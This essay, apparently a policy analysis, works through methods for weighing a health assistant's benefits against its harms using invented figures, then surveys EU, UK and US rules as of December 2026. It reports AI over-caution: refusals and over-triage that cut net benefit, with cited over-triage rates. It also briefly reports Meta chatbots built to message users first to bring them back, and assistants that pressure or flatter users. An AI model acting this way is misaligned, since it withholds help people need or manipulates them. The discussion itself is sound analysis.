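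During longer trials, however, the product changes. Google and Fab AI argue that schools need quick answers, but even their short trial began with Gemini 2.5 Pro and ended with 3.0 Pro. In the second year of a trial in Tennessee, Khan Academy made its tutor open automatically, and it redesigned the tutor after the trial.

The insurer can measure early effects without giving up the chance to measure later ones. It could measure delays in urgent care after three months, then ask 400 members on the waiting list to go without the assistant for a year and compare them with 400 who have it. Groups of that size would be large enough to detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations in a skill such as judging written cases without help. The waiting members would keep the nurse line, and if the early results showed a large benefit, the insurer should give them the assistant before the year ended.

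## Weighing benefits against side effects

By now the insurer might know that members with its assistant see a doctor sooner, but that some of them sleep worse. It still has to decide whether the benefit is worth the side effect. Most methods for deciding this come from medicines regulators and safety engineers, who have made such decisions for decades. Some are written arguments with no arithmetic, while others reduce everything to one number. An assessor should usually start with a written argument, because even the simplest calculation requires someone to decide which effects to include.

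### A structured written judgment

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a new drug only if its benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) describes the table that reviewers fill in, which has four rows: the condition, the current treatments, the benefit, and the risk and how to manage it. In each row, reviewers write down the evidence and its uncertainties, then their conclusions and reasons. They weigh everything together in a final passage.

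Using the invented figures from earlier sections, the insurer's table might look like this:

| | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Most members' symptoms are minor, but some need care the same day | A wrong answer can cause lasting injury, so even a low error rate matters |
| Current options | With web search, the nurse line or waiting, 8.55% delay urgent care too long | Many members need better help, but the nurse line already works well |
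| Benefit | With the assistant, 6% delay too long; few Spanish speakers took part in the study | A real gain overall, but unproven in Spanish |
| Risk and its management | People who would have called the nurse delay twice as often | Acceptable if every reply offers the nurse line |

The insurer could decide to release the assistant in English, with a link to the nurse line, and repeat the study in Spanish.

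FDA tolerates more risk and uncertainty when a disease is serious and has no good treatment, and less when the users may be healthy or have safer options. Most people who ask a health assistant a question are fairly healthy and could ask someone else, so by this standard the insurer should tolerate little serious risk. FDA is also more willing to approve a risky drug if patients can tell early whether it is helping and stop taking it if it isn't. Health advice rarely meets this condition, because someone who has wrongly been told to rest feels reassured and has no reason to stop resting.

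EMA, the European Medicines Agency, adapted a general guide to decision-making for the same purpose. IMI PROTECT's *PrOACT-URL* lists its eight steps, which the insurer could apply as follows:

1. Problem: state what the insurer has to decide, and for whom.
2. Objectives: list the effects it wants and the effects it wants to avoid.
3. Alternatives: include restricted versions of the assistant as well as full release and withdrawal.
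4. Consequences: estimate how each alternative would perform on each objective.
5. Trade-offs: judge the balance between the good and bad effects.
6. Uncertainty: ask how far errors in the estimates could change that balance.
7. Risk attitude: state how cautious the decision-maker is, and why.
8. Linked decisions: check that the decision is consistent with earlier ones and with those likely to follow.

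The third step is easy to skip, but doing so can lead to a worse decision, because the best option is often a restricted release that nobody listed.

FDA acknowledges that its assessments involve subjective judgment, so two panels could agree on every fact in the insurer's table and still reach opposite conclusions. The table at least shows where they disagree. FDA also accepts calculations that combine benefits and risks, but treats them as only one input to its decision.

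### Reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable

The duty to keep reducing risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate applies even after an assistant meets its limits, and it can also be used to test individual safeguards. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), still uses the legal definition of this duty from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to prevent five bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

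An assessor can apply the test in four steps:

1. Compare the existing safeguards with recognised good practice and add whatever is missing.
2. List further measures that would reduce the risk.
3. Estimate how much each one would reduce the risk and what it would cost.
4. Adopt each measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction.

For new technology, the UK's Health and Safety Executive expects companies to follow existing good practice as far as it applies, and then to compare the risk directly with the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it. With AI assistants, the first step is difficult because the industry has little settled good practice.

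The fourth step is stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit test. Suppose a nurse could phone every member whose symptoms suggest a clot, at a cost of $600,000 a year. The calls would prevent five serious harms, which the insurer values at $100,000 each. Under an ordinary test, the insurer would not make the calls, because they cost more than the $500,000 of harm they prevent. Under HSE's rule it should make them, because a cost 1.2 times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. If the calls cost $20 million, or 40 times the benefit, the insurer could reasonably refuse.

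HSE gives no formula for when a disproportion becomes "gross", but says it can be greater when the initial risk is larger. The test also assumes that the activity will go ahead, so it can show that the insurer should add the phone calls, but not whether members are better off with the assistant than without it.

### Numbers needed to treat and to harm

Doctors often express a treatment's benefit as the number needed to treat, which is how many people must receive the treatment for one more person to benefit. To calculate it, an assessor measures how often the outcome occurs with the assistant and with the comparator, subtracts one rate from the other, and divides 1 by the difference. If the assistant reduces dangerous delays from 8.55% to 6%, the difference is 2.55 percentage points, so about 39 people must use it to prevent one delay. The number needed to harm is the same calculation for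 a bad outcome that becomes more common. Among members who would have called the nurse, delays rise from 3% to 6%, which is one extra delay for every 33 people.

The number needed to harm helps readers see when a large percentage increase is a small absolute one. A headline that an assistant "doubles the risk" of a psychiatric crisis could describe a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The number needed to harm would then be 10,000, meaning one extra crisis for every 10,000 users. The FDA asks drug companies to report both the relative change and the absolute difference for this kind of outcome.

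Neither number includes severity. "One in 50 benefits and one in 2,000 is harmed" sounds reassuring if the harm is a bad night's sleep, but not if it is a death. Both numbers also depend on what the assistant is compared with and how long people use it, so an assessor can't compare a figure for one month with a figure for one year. They are also hard to interpret when a result is uncertain. If a trial is compatible with anything from 6 percentage points fewer delays to 1 point more, the assistant could help as many as one person in 17, harm as many as one in 100, or have no effect.

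### Scoring on several weighted criteria

When an assistant has many different effects, an assessor can score each one and add up the scores. Decision analysts call this multi-criteria decision analysis. In EMA field tests, participants began by drawing a tree of a drug's favourable and unfavourable effects, then made a table with the definition, unit and range of each effect. The full method has five steps:

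1. List the effects and set the worst and best plausible value for each.
2. Convert each option's results to scores from 0 (worst) to 100 (best).
3. Give each effect a weight that reflects how much the change from worst to best matters. The weights add up to 1.
4. Multiply each score by its weight and add the results: total = Σ *wᵢsᵢ*.
5. Change the weights to see whether a different option wins.

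In an invented example, the insurer compares a cautious version of its assistant with a more direct one.

| Effect, with its worst and best values | Weight | Cautious | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies missed per 1,000 (20 to 0) | 0.6 | 5, scores 75 | 15, scores 25 |
| Unnecessary urgent visits per 1,000 mild cases (400 to 0) | 0.3 | 300, scores 25 | 100, scores 75 |
| Minutes to a clear answer (10 to 0) | 0.1 | 8, scores 20 | 2, scores 80 |
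| Total | | 54.5 | 45.5 |

The cautious version wins. If the first two weights were 0.5 and 0.4, the direct version would win by 50.5 to 49.5 with the same test results. Reasonable people could choose either set of weights, so the insurer should report that the ranking depends on them.

The choice of range can also distort the result. If an assessor sets the worst value for missed emergencies at 100 per 1,000 instead of 20 but keeps the weight at 0.6, the two versions score 95 and 85 on that row, and the direct version wins by 81.5 to 66.5. The weight should have risen with the range, because avoiding 100 missed emergencies matters more than avoiding 20. An assessor who asks only "how important are missed emergencies?" will make this mistake.

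EMA's project on these methods concluded that a full model is most useful for difficult or contentious cases, such as a drug whose benefits and risks are nearly balanced. Simpler cases may need only the eight steps of PrOACT-URL and no modelling.

### Net benefit in quality-adjusted life years

A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is one year of life in full health. Health economists give each state of health a weight, with 1 for full health and 0 for being dead, and multiply the weight by the time a person spends in that state. The weights usually come from surveys. If people consider ten years with chronic anxiety as good as eight years in full health, the weight for chronic anxiety is 0.8, and a person loses 0.2 QALYs for each year they have it.

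To find an assistant's net benefit, an assessor estimates how many people it helps and harms relative to the comparator and how many QALYs each of them gains or loses, then subtracts the total loss from the total gain. With *N* users, the net benefit is *N*(*bg* − *hl*), where *b* is the share of users who benefit, *g* is their average gain, *h* is the share who are harmed and *l* is their average loss.

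The assessor can also subtract the health that the same money would have bought elsewhere. If an assistant gains 50 QALYs and costs $2 million, and the health system can usually gain one QALY for $100,000, the money would have bought 20 QALYs, so the net gain is 30 QALYs.

QALYs leave out any harm that doesn't affect health, such as a loss of privacy or savings. They also make the result sensitive to very mild effects that are common. If one night of poor sleep lowers a person's weight by 0.1 for a day, that person loses about 0.00027 QALYs. If a million users each have one such night, the total loss is about 274 QALYs, so a small error in the survey weight could reverse the assessment.

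### Two methods made for AI

#### The SCSP tables

The *Framework for Identifying Highly Consequential AI Use Cases* (2023) is meant to help regulators choose which uses of AI deserve their attention. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a US organisation concerned with technology and national competitiveness, developed it with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. A regulator first checks whether a use could have important effects, then assesses its harms and benefits in parallel, decides whether it is highly consequential, and reassesses it periodically.

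The framework pairs ten categories of harm with ten of benefit. For instance, it pairs physical injury with physical health, and "operational degradation", which includes lost skills, with operational improvement. The regulator rates each harm from 1 to 5 on four aspects of severity: how acute it is, how widely it spreads, whether it falls disproportionately on some people, and how long it lasts. The regulator also gives each harm four ratings for likelihood, including how hard the fault is to detect in time and whether people can opt out. Benefits get four ratings for impact and two for likelihood. The regulator can then average the ratings within each category, weight the categories and compare the totals, or check whether any single harm exceeds a threshold.

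The tables work well as a checklist, because an assessor who has filled in "companionship" as a benefit also has to consider "addiction/attention hijacking" as a side effect. Averages and totals are less sound, because they treat the gaps between ratings as equal, even though SCSP warns that a 4 does not mean exactly twice as much as a 2. Some of the scoring instructions also combine separate criteria in one rating. Under physical health, SCSP allows the top benefit rating if the system clearly improves health "or" if it gives sufficient warnings of danger, so an assistant that does nothing to improve health could still score 5 for its warnings.

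#### AI Harmonics

Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, avoid assigning sizes to harms and use only their order. Their reason is that people may agree that an injury is worse than a financial loss without agreeing how many times worse. The method has four steps:

1. Collect reports of AI incidents and label each with a category of harm and the groups of people affected.
2. Put the groups in order of severity, from 1 to *M*.
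3. For each category, calculate the share of the harm that falls at each level.
4. Calculate a score between 0 and 1 for each category, and give the highest scores priority.

Vei and colleagues calculate the score by plotting severity against the cumulative share of harm and measuring the area under the curve, which equals (average severity rank − ½) ÷ *M*. They applied it to 816 expert annotations of incidents from the public AIAAIC database and sorted the affected people into nine groups. Political and economic harm had the highest score, 0.85, followed by physical and psychological harm at 0.73. Financial and business harm had the lowest, 0.51.

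In this application, severity depends on who was harmed rather than how badly. Artists and content creators have rank 1, vulnerable groups 7, government 8 and the general public 9, so a worker's death (rank 5) would count for less than a minor nuisance to the general public. Vei and colleagues describe this order as illustrative and let users choose another, but the choice can determine the result, since the score for physical harm ranges from 0.13 to 0.86 across all possible orders. The category rankings barely changed when the researchers swapped neighbouring groups up to five times, but those swaps alter the order only slightly.

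Vei and colleagues also present the score as a measure of how concentrated harm is, but a category scores 0.5 whether all its harm falls on the middle group or is spread evenly over all nine groups. The score also ignores the number of people harmed. Suppose an assessor ranks injuries on the insurer's four-level severity scale instead of ranking groups. Assistant A has caused 10,000 harms, 98% at level 1 and 2% at level 4 (death or permanent disability). Assistant B has caused ten harms, all at level 3. A scores 0.14 and B scores 0.63, although A has killed or permanently disabled 200 people.

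AI Harmonics doesn't account for benefits, so it can't show whether an assistant is worth having. It could help the insurer decide which complaints to investigate first, provided that the insurer ranks the injuries themselves and reports the number of cases beside each score.

### A worked example

In this example with invented figures, an assistant for health questions has a million users. Over a year, 2% of them gain 0.01 QALYs each, about four days in full health, because they get treatment sooner. Another 0.05% lose 0.3 QALYs each because they wait too long or become seriously distressed. These gains and losses are relative to the comparator.

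| | People | QALYs each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 20,000 | +0.01 | +200 |
| Harm | 500 | −0.3 | −150 |
| Net | | | +50 |

The number needed to treat is 50 and the number needed to harm is 2,000, so the assistant helps 40 people for each person it harms. But the average harm is 30 times as large as the average benefit (0.3 ÷ 0.01), so the assistant does more good than harm only because 40 is greater than 30. In general, an assistant does more good than harm if the number needed to harm divided by the number needed to treat is greater than the average harm divided by the average benefit.

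The net benefit disappears if 0.067% of users are harmed, because 667 harms of 0.3 QALYs each would cancel out the 200 QALYs gained. The estimated rate is 0.05%, so the assistant would do more harm than good if the true rate were more than a third higher.

Some people think that causing a harm is worse than failing to provide an equal benefit. If the deployer counts each harm double, the result falls from +50 to −100. The result reaches zero when harms count for a third more than benefits, so anyone who gives harms more weight than that would reject a full release.

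#### When a small group bears most of the harm

Now suppose that 5% of users, perhaps people with a history of psychosis or a serious chronic illness, bear 60% of the harm but benefit at the same rate as everyone else.

| QALYs | 50,000 vulnerable users | 950,000 other users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | +10 | +190 | +200 |
| Harm | −90 | −60 | −150 |
| Net | −80 | +130 | +50 |
| Net if harm counts double | −170 | +70 | −100 |

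Full release yields +50 and withdrawal yields 0, but releasing the assistant to everyone except the vulnerable group yields +130. This option still has a net benefit when harms count double, so people who disagree about how to weigh harms could agree on it. The FDA does something similar when it approves a drug only for the patients who gain from it.

A safeguard could be better than excluding vulnerable users. If the assistant passed them to a nurse at the first sign of trouble, and this removed all their extra harm without reducing their benefit, the total would be +140. Any reduction in their harm improves on full release, but a safeguard is better than exclusion only if it removes at least 89% of the harm, so that what remains is smaller than the group's benefit of 10 QALYs. A deployer with a weaker safeguard should exclude the group until it has a better one.

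The deployer can't identify vulnerable users perfectly. Suppose its screening questions find 80% of them but also turn away 10% of everyone else. The total is then about +101, still twice as good as full release. Screening is worthwhile unless it turns away nearly half of the other users. The calculation assumes that people who are turned away go back to their usual sources. If they open a less careful chatbot instead, excluding them could leave them worse off.

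### The cost of over-cautious answers

A deployer can reduce harm by making its assistant refuse more questions or send more people to a doctor, but people lose something when it withholds a useful answer. Rama Elluru, a senior director at SCSP, told Axios in *A new way to classify powerful AI* (2023) that missing out on the benefits of AI is "a big harm in itself". Companies have a reason to overlook this harm, since users probably won't know what good advice they missed but may sue over bad advice they followed.

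Suppose the assistant in the worked example, which produces 200 QALYs of benefit and 150 of harm, starts refusing every question that mentions a medicine. This prevents 40% of the harm but also removes 35% of the benefit, leaving 130 QALYs of benefit and 90 of harm. The assistant now injures fewer people, but its users as a whole are worse off because the net benefit drops from 50 QALYs to 40. With these starting totals, a safeguard increases the net benefit only if the share of harm it prevents is more than 1.33 times the share of benefit it removes.

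Over-triage should be weighed the same way. Suppose a missed emergency reduces health by an average of 0.05 QALYs and an unnecessary urgent visit reduces it by 0.0005, or about four hours. One missed emergency then does as much harm as 100 unnecessary visits, so the assistant should recommend urgent care whenever the chance of an emergency is above about 1%.

The best level of caution therefore depends on who is asking. In the psychiatric triage study, GPT-4o missed no emergencies but over-triaged 68% of routine cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro missed one emergency in 28 and over-triaged 7% of routine cases. If those rates held in use, GPT-4o would do less harm only if there were more than about one emergency for every six routine cases. That might be true of a crisis line, but probably not of a general health assistant.

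Unnecessary visits also lengthen the emergency department queue for people who never used the assistant. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* addresses this kind of side effect in industry. If a safety measure transfers risk to other people, the assessor has to subtract the added risk from the measure's benefits.

### Objections to trading harms against benefits

#### The people harmed are not the people who benefit

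In the worked example, 500 people each lose nearly four months of healthy life so that 20,000 others can gain about four days each. Adding up the totals does not compensate the people who were harmed.

One reply is that nobody knows in advance who will be harmed. Before using the assistant, the average user can expect a net gain of 0.00005 QALYs, or 26 minutes, so each user could reasonably accept the risk. This reply works only if users face similar risks and know about them. A vulnerable user in the example can expect to lose about 14 hours, and other people's gains don't make up for that loss.

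Safety regulators therefore consider the people at highest risk as well as the average. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) gives the example of domestic gas. In the late 1990s, gas killed about one person in 1.5 million in Britain each year, a risk many people would consider negligible. But tenants of landlords who skipped safety checks faced a higher risk, and HSE responded with enforcement and publicity. For industrial sites, HSE judges individual risk by the people in the greatest danger. An assessor of an AI assistant can likewise report net benefit for each group and treat a clear loss in any group as a reason to change the product.

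The people who make the decision may also be safer than the people it affects. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts judged AI users and the public most vulnerable, but said developers and governing bodies were most responsible for reducing the risks. Saeri and colleagues argue that this mismatch weakens the incentive to act. Including users among those who set the weights would make the conflict of interest harder to ignore, though it would not remove it.

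#### Some harms should not be traded

A death that costs someone 40 years of healthy life counts the same in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) as 4,000 people each losing 0.01 QALYs. Many people would deny that any number of small conveniences can justify a death. They may also think that some acts, such as encouraging a teenager to attempt suicide, are wrong however much the assistant helps its other users.

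HSE applies fixed limits before weighing benefits against risks. Its framework divides risks into three regions. In the top region, a risk is unacceptable whatever its benefits, apart from exceptional cases. In the middle region, people may tolerate a risk for its benefits, provided those responsible have reduced it as far as reasonably practicable. In the bottom region, the risk is so small that regulators usually require no further action. The unacceptable region begins at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers, and at 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom someone else imposes the risk. The bottom region is below 1 in a million for both.

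These numbers would be poor targets for an AI assistant. With a million users, a limit of 1 in 10,000 would permit 100 deaths a year. HSE stresses that it based its upper limits on the activities that are hardest to control, and that most industries do much better. The order of the steps is still worth copying. Suppose the deployer in the worked example had decided in advance that no group may have more than a 0.1% chance of serious harm in a year. The average user's risk of 0.05% is within that limit, but the vulnerable group's risk of 0.6% exceeds it, so the deployer would have to protect or exclude that group before weighing benefits against side effects.

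A fixed limit on deaths can lead to more deaths if it ignores what would have happened without the assistant. Suppose 120 people die in a year after an assistant misjudges their symptoms, but 200 of the same users would have died if they had used web search instead. A limit of 100 deaths would ban a product that saves 80 lives. For missed diagnoses, which also happen without AI, the limit should therefore apply to the extra harm in each group relative to the alternative. An absolute ban makes more sense for conduct that the deployer can prevent and that has no benefit to weigh against it, such as giving a suicidal person instructions for suicide. No test can prove that such conduct will never occur, so in practice the ban means the deployer has to fix any case it finds, whatever the totals are.

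#### Rare disasters can dominate the result

Suppose there is some chance each year that a faulty update makes the assistant give everyone bad advice, and that one user in ten loses 0.1 QALYs before anyone notices. The total loss would be 10,000 QALYs. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 10 QALYs, and the net benefit in the worked example falls from +50 to +40. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is 100 QALYs, and the net benefit falls to −50. Nobody can measure this chance for a new product, so whether the net benefit comes out positive or negative depends on a guess.

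Expert opinion doesn't solve this problem. The panel that Saeri and colleagues surveyed in late 2025 gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations and governments took no new measures. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues caution that these figures are expert beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. The figures also cover AI as a whole, so an assessor can't attribute them to one insurer's assistant.

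Limiting the size of a disaster is often easier than estimating its probability. If the deployer gives each update to 1% of users first and watches the results, the same fault causes a loss of 100 QALYs instead of 10,000. Even at a probability of 1 in 100, the expected loss is then only 1 QALY. A separate limit on large accidents also helps. HSE treats an accident that could kill 50 or more people at a major industrial site, such as a chemical plant, as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. A deployer could likewise limit how many people a single fault may harm.

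#### The figures look more precise than they are

Almost nobody knows harm rates well enough to support a result of "+50 QALYs". Few studies of chatbot use have been large enough to detect an effect on 1 person in 2,000, and the value of 0.3 for each harm covers very different injuries.

The assessor should therefore replace each single figure with a range. If between 1.5% and 2.5% of users benefit and between 0.02% and 0.1% come to harm, the benefit is between 150 and 250 QALYs and the harm between 60 and 300. The net result could then be anywhere from −150 to +190, so the evidence supports a conclusion of "probably beneficial, but possibly harmful" rather than a single figure of +50.

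Ranges also show what to study next. Here, uncertainty about the harm rate changes the result by 240 QALYs and uncertainty about the benefit rate by only 100, so the next study should measure harm. If the true harm rate is 0.05%, the assessor would have to follow roughly 90,000 users to be reasonably sure that it is below the break-even rate of 0.067%, and would also need a comparison group if some of them would have come to harm without the assistant. A deployer that can't afford such a study can look for a decision that remains the best choice across most of the range. In the worked example, excluding or protecting the vulnerable group is better than full release even if the total harm is only a fifth of the estimate, as long as that group suffers 60% of it.

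## What regulators can require before and after release

A regulator may have to rule on an assistant when the evidence is no better than in the last example, where a million users could gain 190 quality-adjusted life years or lose 150. It also needs legal power to act on its conclusion. As of December 2026, regulators have such powers over medical devices. The EU has adopted them for other high-risk AI but postponed their start. Regulators have much weaker powers over the general-purpose assistants that most people use.

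### Five possible decisions

Each decision open to a regulator needs different evidence.

| Decision | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Results within limits set before testing, and no group worse off than with the comparator | An assistant that helps people decide how soon to seek care |
| Allow with conditions | The same, with a gap that a safeguard or later monitoring can cover | Every reply must offer the nurse line |
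| Restrict by age or use | One group or one use accounts for most of the harm, and the company can identify it reliably | No advice on doses |
| Order a change | A fault that testers can reproduce, and a test showing that the change fixes it | The assistant must ask about recent travel |
| Withdraw | More harm than people would suffer with their next-best option, or a severe fault that nobody can fix quickly | Advice that sends emergencies home after every attempted repair |

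A regulator can act on weaker evidence when it can easily reverse the decision. Ten well-documented cases of an assistant telling people with chest pain to rest would justify switching off its symptom advice for a week, even if nobody knew how many users it had helped. Before a permanent ban, the regulator needs to compare the assistant with what users would do without it. Even a temporary suspension can hurt people who are relying on the product if it is sudden. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (Liu and Liu, 2026) argues that a suspended health assistant should still connect people to crisis services or human help where these exist.

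### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If an assistant's estimated net benefit ranges from −150 to +190, it stays off the market when the deployer must prove that it does more good than harm, but stays on sale when the regulator must prove the reverse. Such a range is hard to narrow, so the choice of rule may affect the decision more than the data do.

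A drug company has to prove that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. Makers of most consumer goods can sell first, and regulators step in if they find a danger. General-purpose assistants were released under the second approach.

Regulators have good reason to put more of the burden on developers, who hold the conversation logs, know when the model changed, and can randomly give users different versions to see which is safer. A user who suspects that an assistant has made her more anxious can do none of this. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, argues that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though those organisations often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot risks. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is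 best able to prevent the harm.

The main objection is that nobody can prove an assistant safe in advance. To show that serious harm in the worked example stays below the break-even rate, a company would have to follow about 90,000 people, which only the largest companies could afford. If the central estimate of +50 is right, users would also lose 50 quality-adjusted life years for each year spent waiting for proof.

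A workable rule would assign each question to the party that can answer it. The developer would have to prove what repeatable tests can show, such as how often the model misses an emergency when it has all the facts. The deployer would have to show that its own users decide at least as well with the assistant as with the comparator. For harms too rare to find before release, the regulator would accept monitoring instead of proof, but if a credible warning sign appeared, the company would have to show that the product was not responsible, or change it.

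### The law in December 2026

| | Before release | After release | Main gap for general assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Bans and AI disclosure apply now; risk management for high-risk uses starts in December 2027 | Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents | Risk-management duties depend on the intended use |
| UK | Device rules cover products intended for medical use; AI companies allow other testing voluntarily | Device makers must report serious incidents | No law on the safety of the most advanced AI |
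| US, federal | Device rules cover products intended for medical use | Device reports and consumer-protection cases | No specific duty to test chatbots for harm to children |
| US, states | Some require disclosure and suicide protocols | Some allow lawsuits or require incident reports | Rules differ by state and often cover only companions |

#### The EU AI Act

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act turns the idea of acceptable residual risk into a legal duty. The text, which appears on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, applies to the risk from each hazard and to the overall risk of the system. Both must be at a level that "is judged to be acceptable". The company has to reduce risk in a set order:

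1. Remove or reduce the risk through design, as far as technically feasible. A health assistant could have no function for calculating doses.
2. Control what remains. The assistant could pass questions about medicines to a pharmacist.
3. Inform deployers and, where appropriate, train them. The developer could tell an insurer which symptoms the assistant handles badly.

A warning in the instructions can't replace a feasible design change. An early draft required companies to reduce risks as far as possible, but legislators softened this to as far as technically feasible. The softer wording still doesn't mention cost, whereas the British test lets a company stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

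Article 9 leaves the company that puts the system on the market to decide how much risk is acceptable, and for most listed uses the company also checks its own compliance. It must test the system against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand, so an inspector could ask when it wrote them down. Technical standards were supposed to supply more detail, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament Research briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, they had by then published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management.

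Only high-risk systems have to meet Article 9. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as software in a surgical robot, or because its intended use is on a list. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets credit. The list also includes triage of emergency patients, so a hospital's triage assistant would be covered. The insurer's might be too if it operated in Europe. ChatGPT would generally not be covered when someone at home asks it the same question, because OpenAI offers it for general use.

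Article 9 does not apply yet. In mid-2026 the EU adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the standards were late. It moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Other parts of the Act already apply to general assistants. It bans harmful manipulation and the harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, and since 2 December 2026 it has also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images. An assistant that deliberately pressured a lonely user into spending money might break the first two bans, but it would be much harder to apply them to one that merely agrees too readily. The duty to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot kept its August 2026 start date (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). This duty helps users know what they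 are talking to, but it doesn't make the advice safer.

The Act also has two sets of rules for reporting incidents, neither of which suits harms that develop over months. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must track and report serious incidents. Providers of high-risk systems will have to report events such as serious damage to someone's health, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died.

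Some lawyers think the Act demands too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment was mostly cosmetic and postponed the rules without fixing over-regulation or the excessive demands on high-risk systems. But the people those rules were meant to protect will also wait 16 months longer for them. Under either timetable, a triage tool and a general assistant that gives the same advice are still regulated differently.

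#### When an assistant becomes a medical device

In the US and the UK, whether a product is a medical device depends mainly on its intended purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. Regulators infer that purpose largely from what the maker says in its labels, instructions and advertising. US law excludes software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle. It also excludes some tools that support clinicians' decisions, but not those that support patients' decisions.

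Dohnány and colleagues point out that general-purpose chatbots fall outside medical device rules because their makers do not market them as medical products. Suppose two companies sell assistants built on the same model, and both assistants tell a man with a swollen calf to see a doctor that day. The company that advertises a "clot checker" may need a regulator's approval, while the one that advertises a "wellness companion" may avoid review, although its users face the same danger if the answer is wrong.

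Under the intended-purpose test, companies know in advance whether the rules apply, and regulators don't have to approve every program that can discuss symptoms. But the test works badly for a product that can do almost anything. Liu and Liu report OpenAI's figure that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. A disclaimer that the product is not for medical use does little to protect them from wrong answers.

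#### The United Kingdom

The UK has no law specifically on the safety of the most advanced AI. The AI Security Institute tests models with the cooperation of their developers, but it isn't a regulator. On 18 November 2026, a House of Commons committee proposed changing this. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps, including four that bear directly on how regulators judge assistants:

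- The UK has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
- Developers do not have to provide evidence of safety before release.
- They do not have to report incidents.
- The government lacks powers to restrict or halt deployment.

These gaps are linked. Regulators can't judge whether evidence supplied before release is good enough unless there is a limit on risk. Without incident reports, the government would seldom know when to use a power to stop a model. The committee says the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. At present, if the Institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe, nothing guarantees that anyone will act.

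The report is mainly about the most capable models and dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, so its recommendations would not by themselves set a limit on missed blood clots or lost sleep. Enforcement would also be difficult, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. A regulator with the power to stop a model would probably have to block British customers' access to it. That would not work for open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, and the committee asks for stronger safeguards before anyone releases those.

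Other members of Parliament have pressed for something closer to ordinary product testing, in which a maker checks its goods before selling them. In a Commons exchange on 20 May 2026 recorded by Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said that the Institute's analysis had not prevented Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, and cited calls for mandatory vetting before release. A minister had just told MPs that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows the government to bring unregulated chatbots under rules on illegal content. Those powers could help with illegal images but not with most bad medical advice, which is legal.

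The committee's recommendations do not bind the government, and there is no single body to carry them out. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many regulators deal with some AI harms, but none coordinates the others.

#### American states and Congress

American states have moved faster than Congress. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines partly by whether they can meet a user's social needs. As passed, it requires operators to follow a published protocol for conversations about suicide, to disclose that the chatbot is not human where people might be misled, and to remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. New York has required suicide protocols and regular disclosure for AI companions since November 2025. Illinois bars AI from providing therapy but allows licensed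 therapists to use it for administrative work.

These laws mostly require particular safeguards, and none requires a comparison with what users would do without the chatbot. Starting in July 2027, California will require operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. A rise in that number could mean more distress, better detection or more users.

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills by August. In April 2026, U.S. Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced the CHATBOT Act, which would let parents set time limits, change privacy settings and turn off rewards and notifications. By the end of November it had not become law, and no federal statute specifically required chatbot companies to test for harm to children or guard against it.

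### A general duty or specific safeguards

American campaigners disagree about what Congress should do next. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a duty of care that would require companies to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms to minors, test for those harms and publish the results. If a child were hurt anyway, the family could argue in court that the company had not taken reasonable care.

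The group mainly argues that companies can easily drop voluntary promises. It cites a finding that large AI companies had kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Companies also profit from holding users' attention. Leaked documents showed that Meta was training chatbots to message users first, with the stated aim of bringing them back. The group also cites Common Sense Media's poor rating of ChatGPT for Teens. It argues that a duty to assess risks could have led OpenAI to catch the problem before launch, but nobody can check this because no such duty existed.

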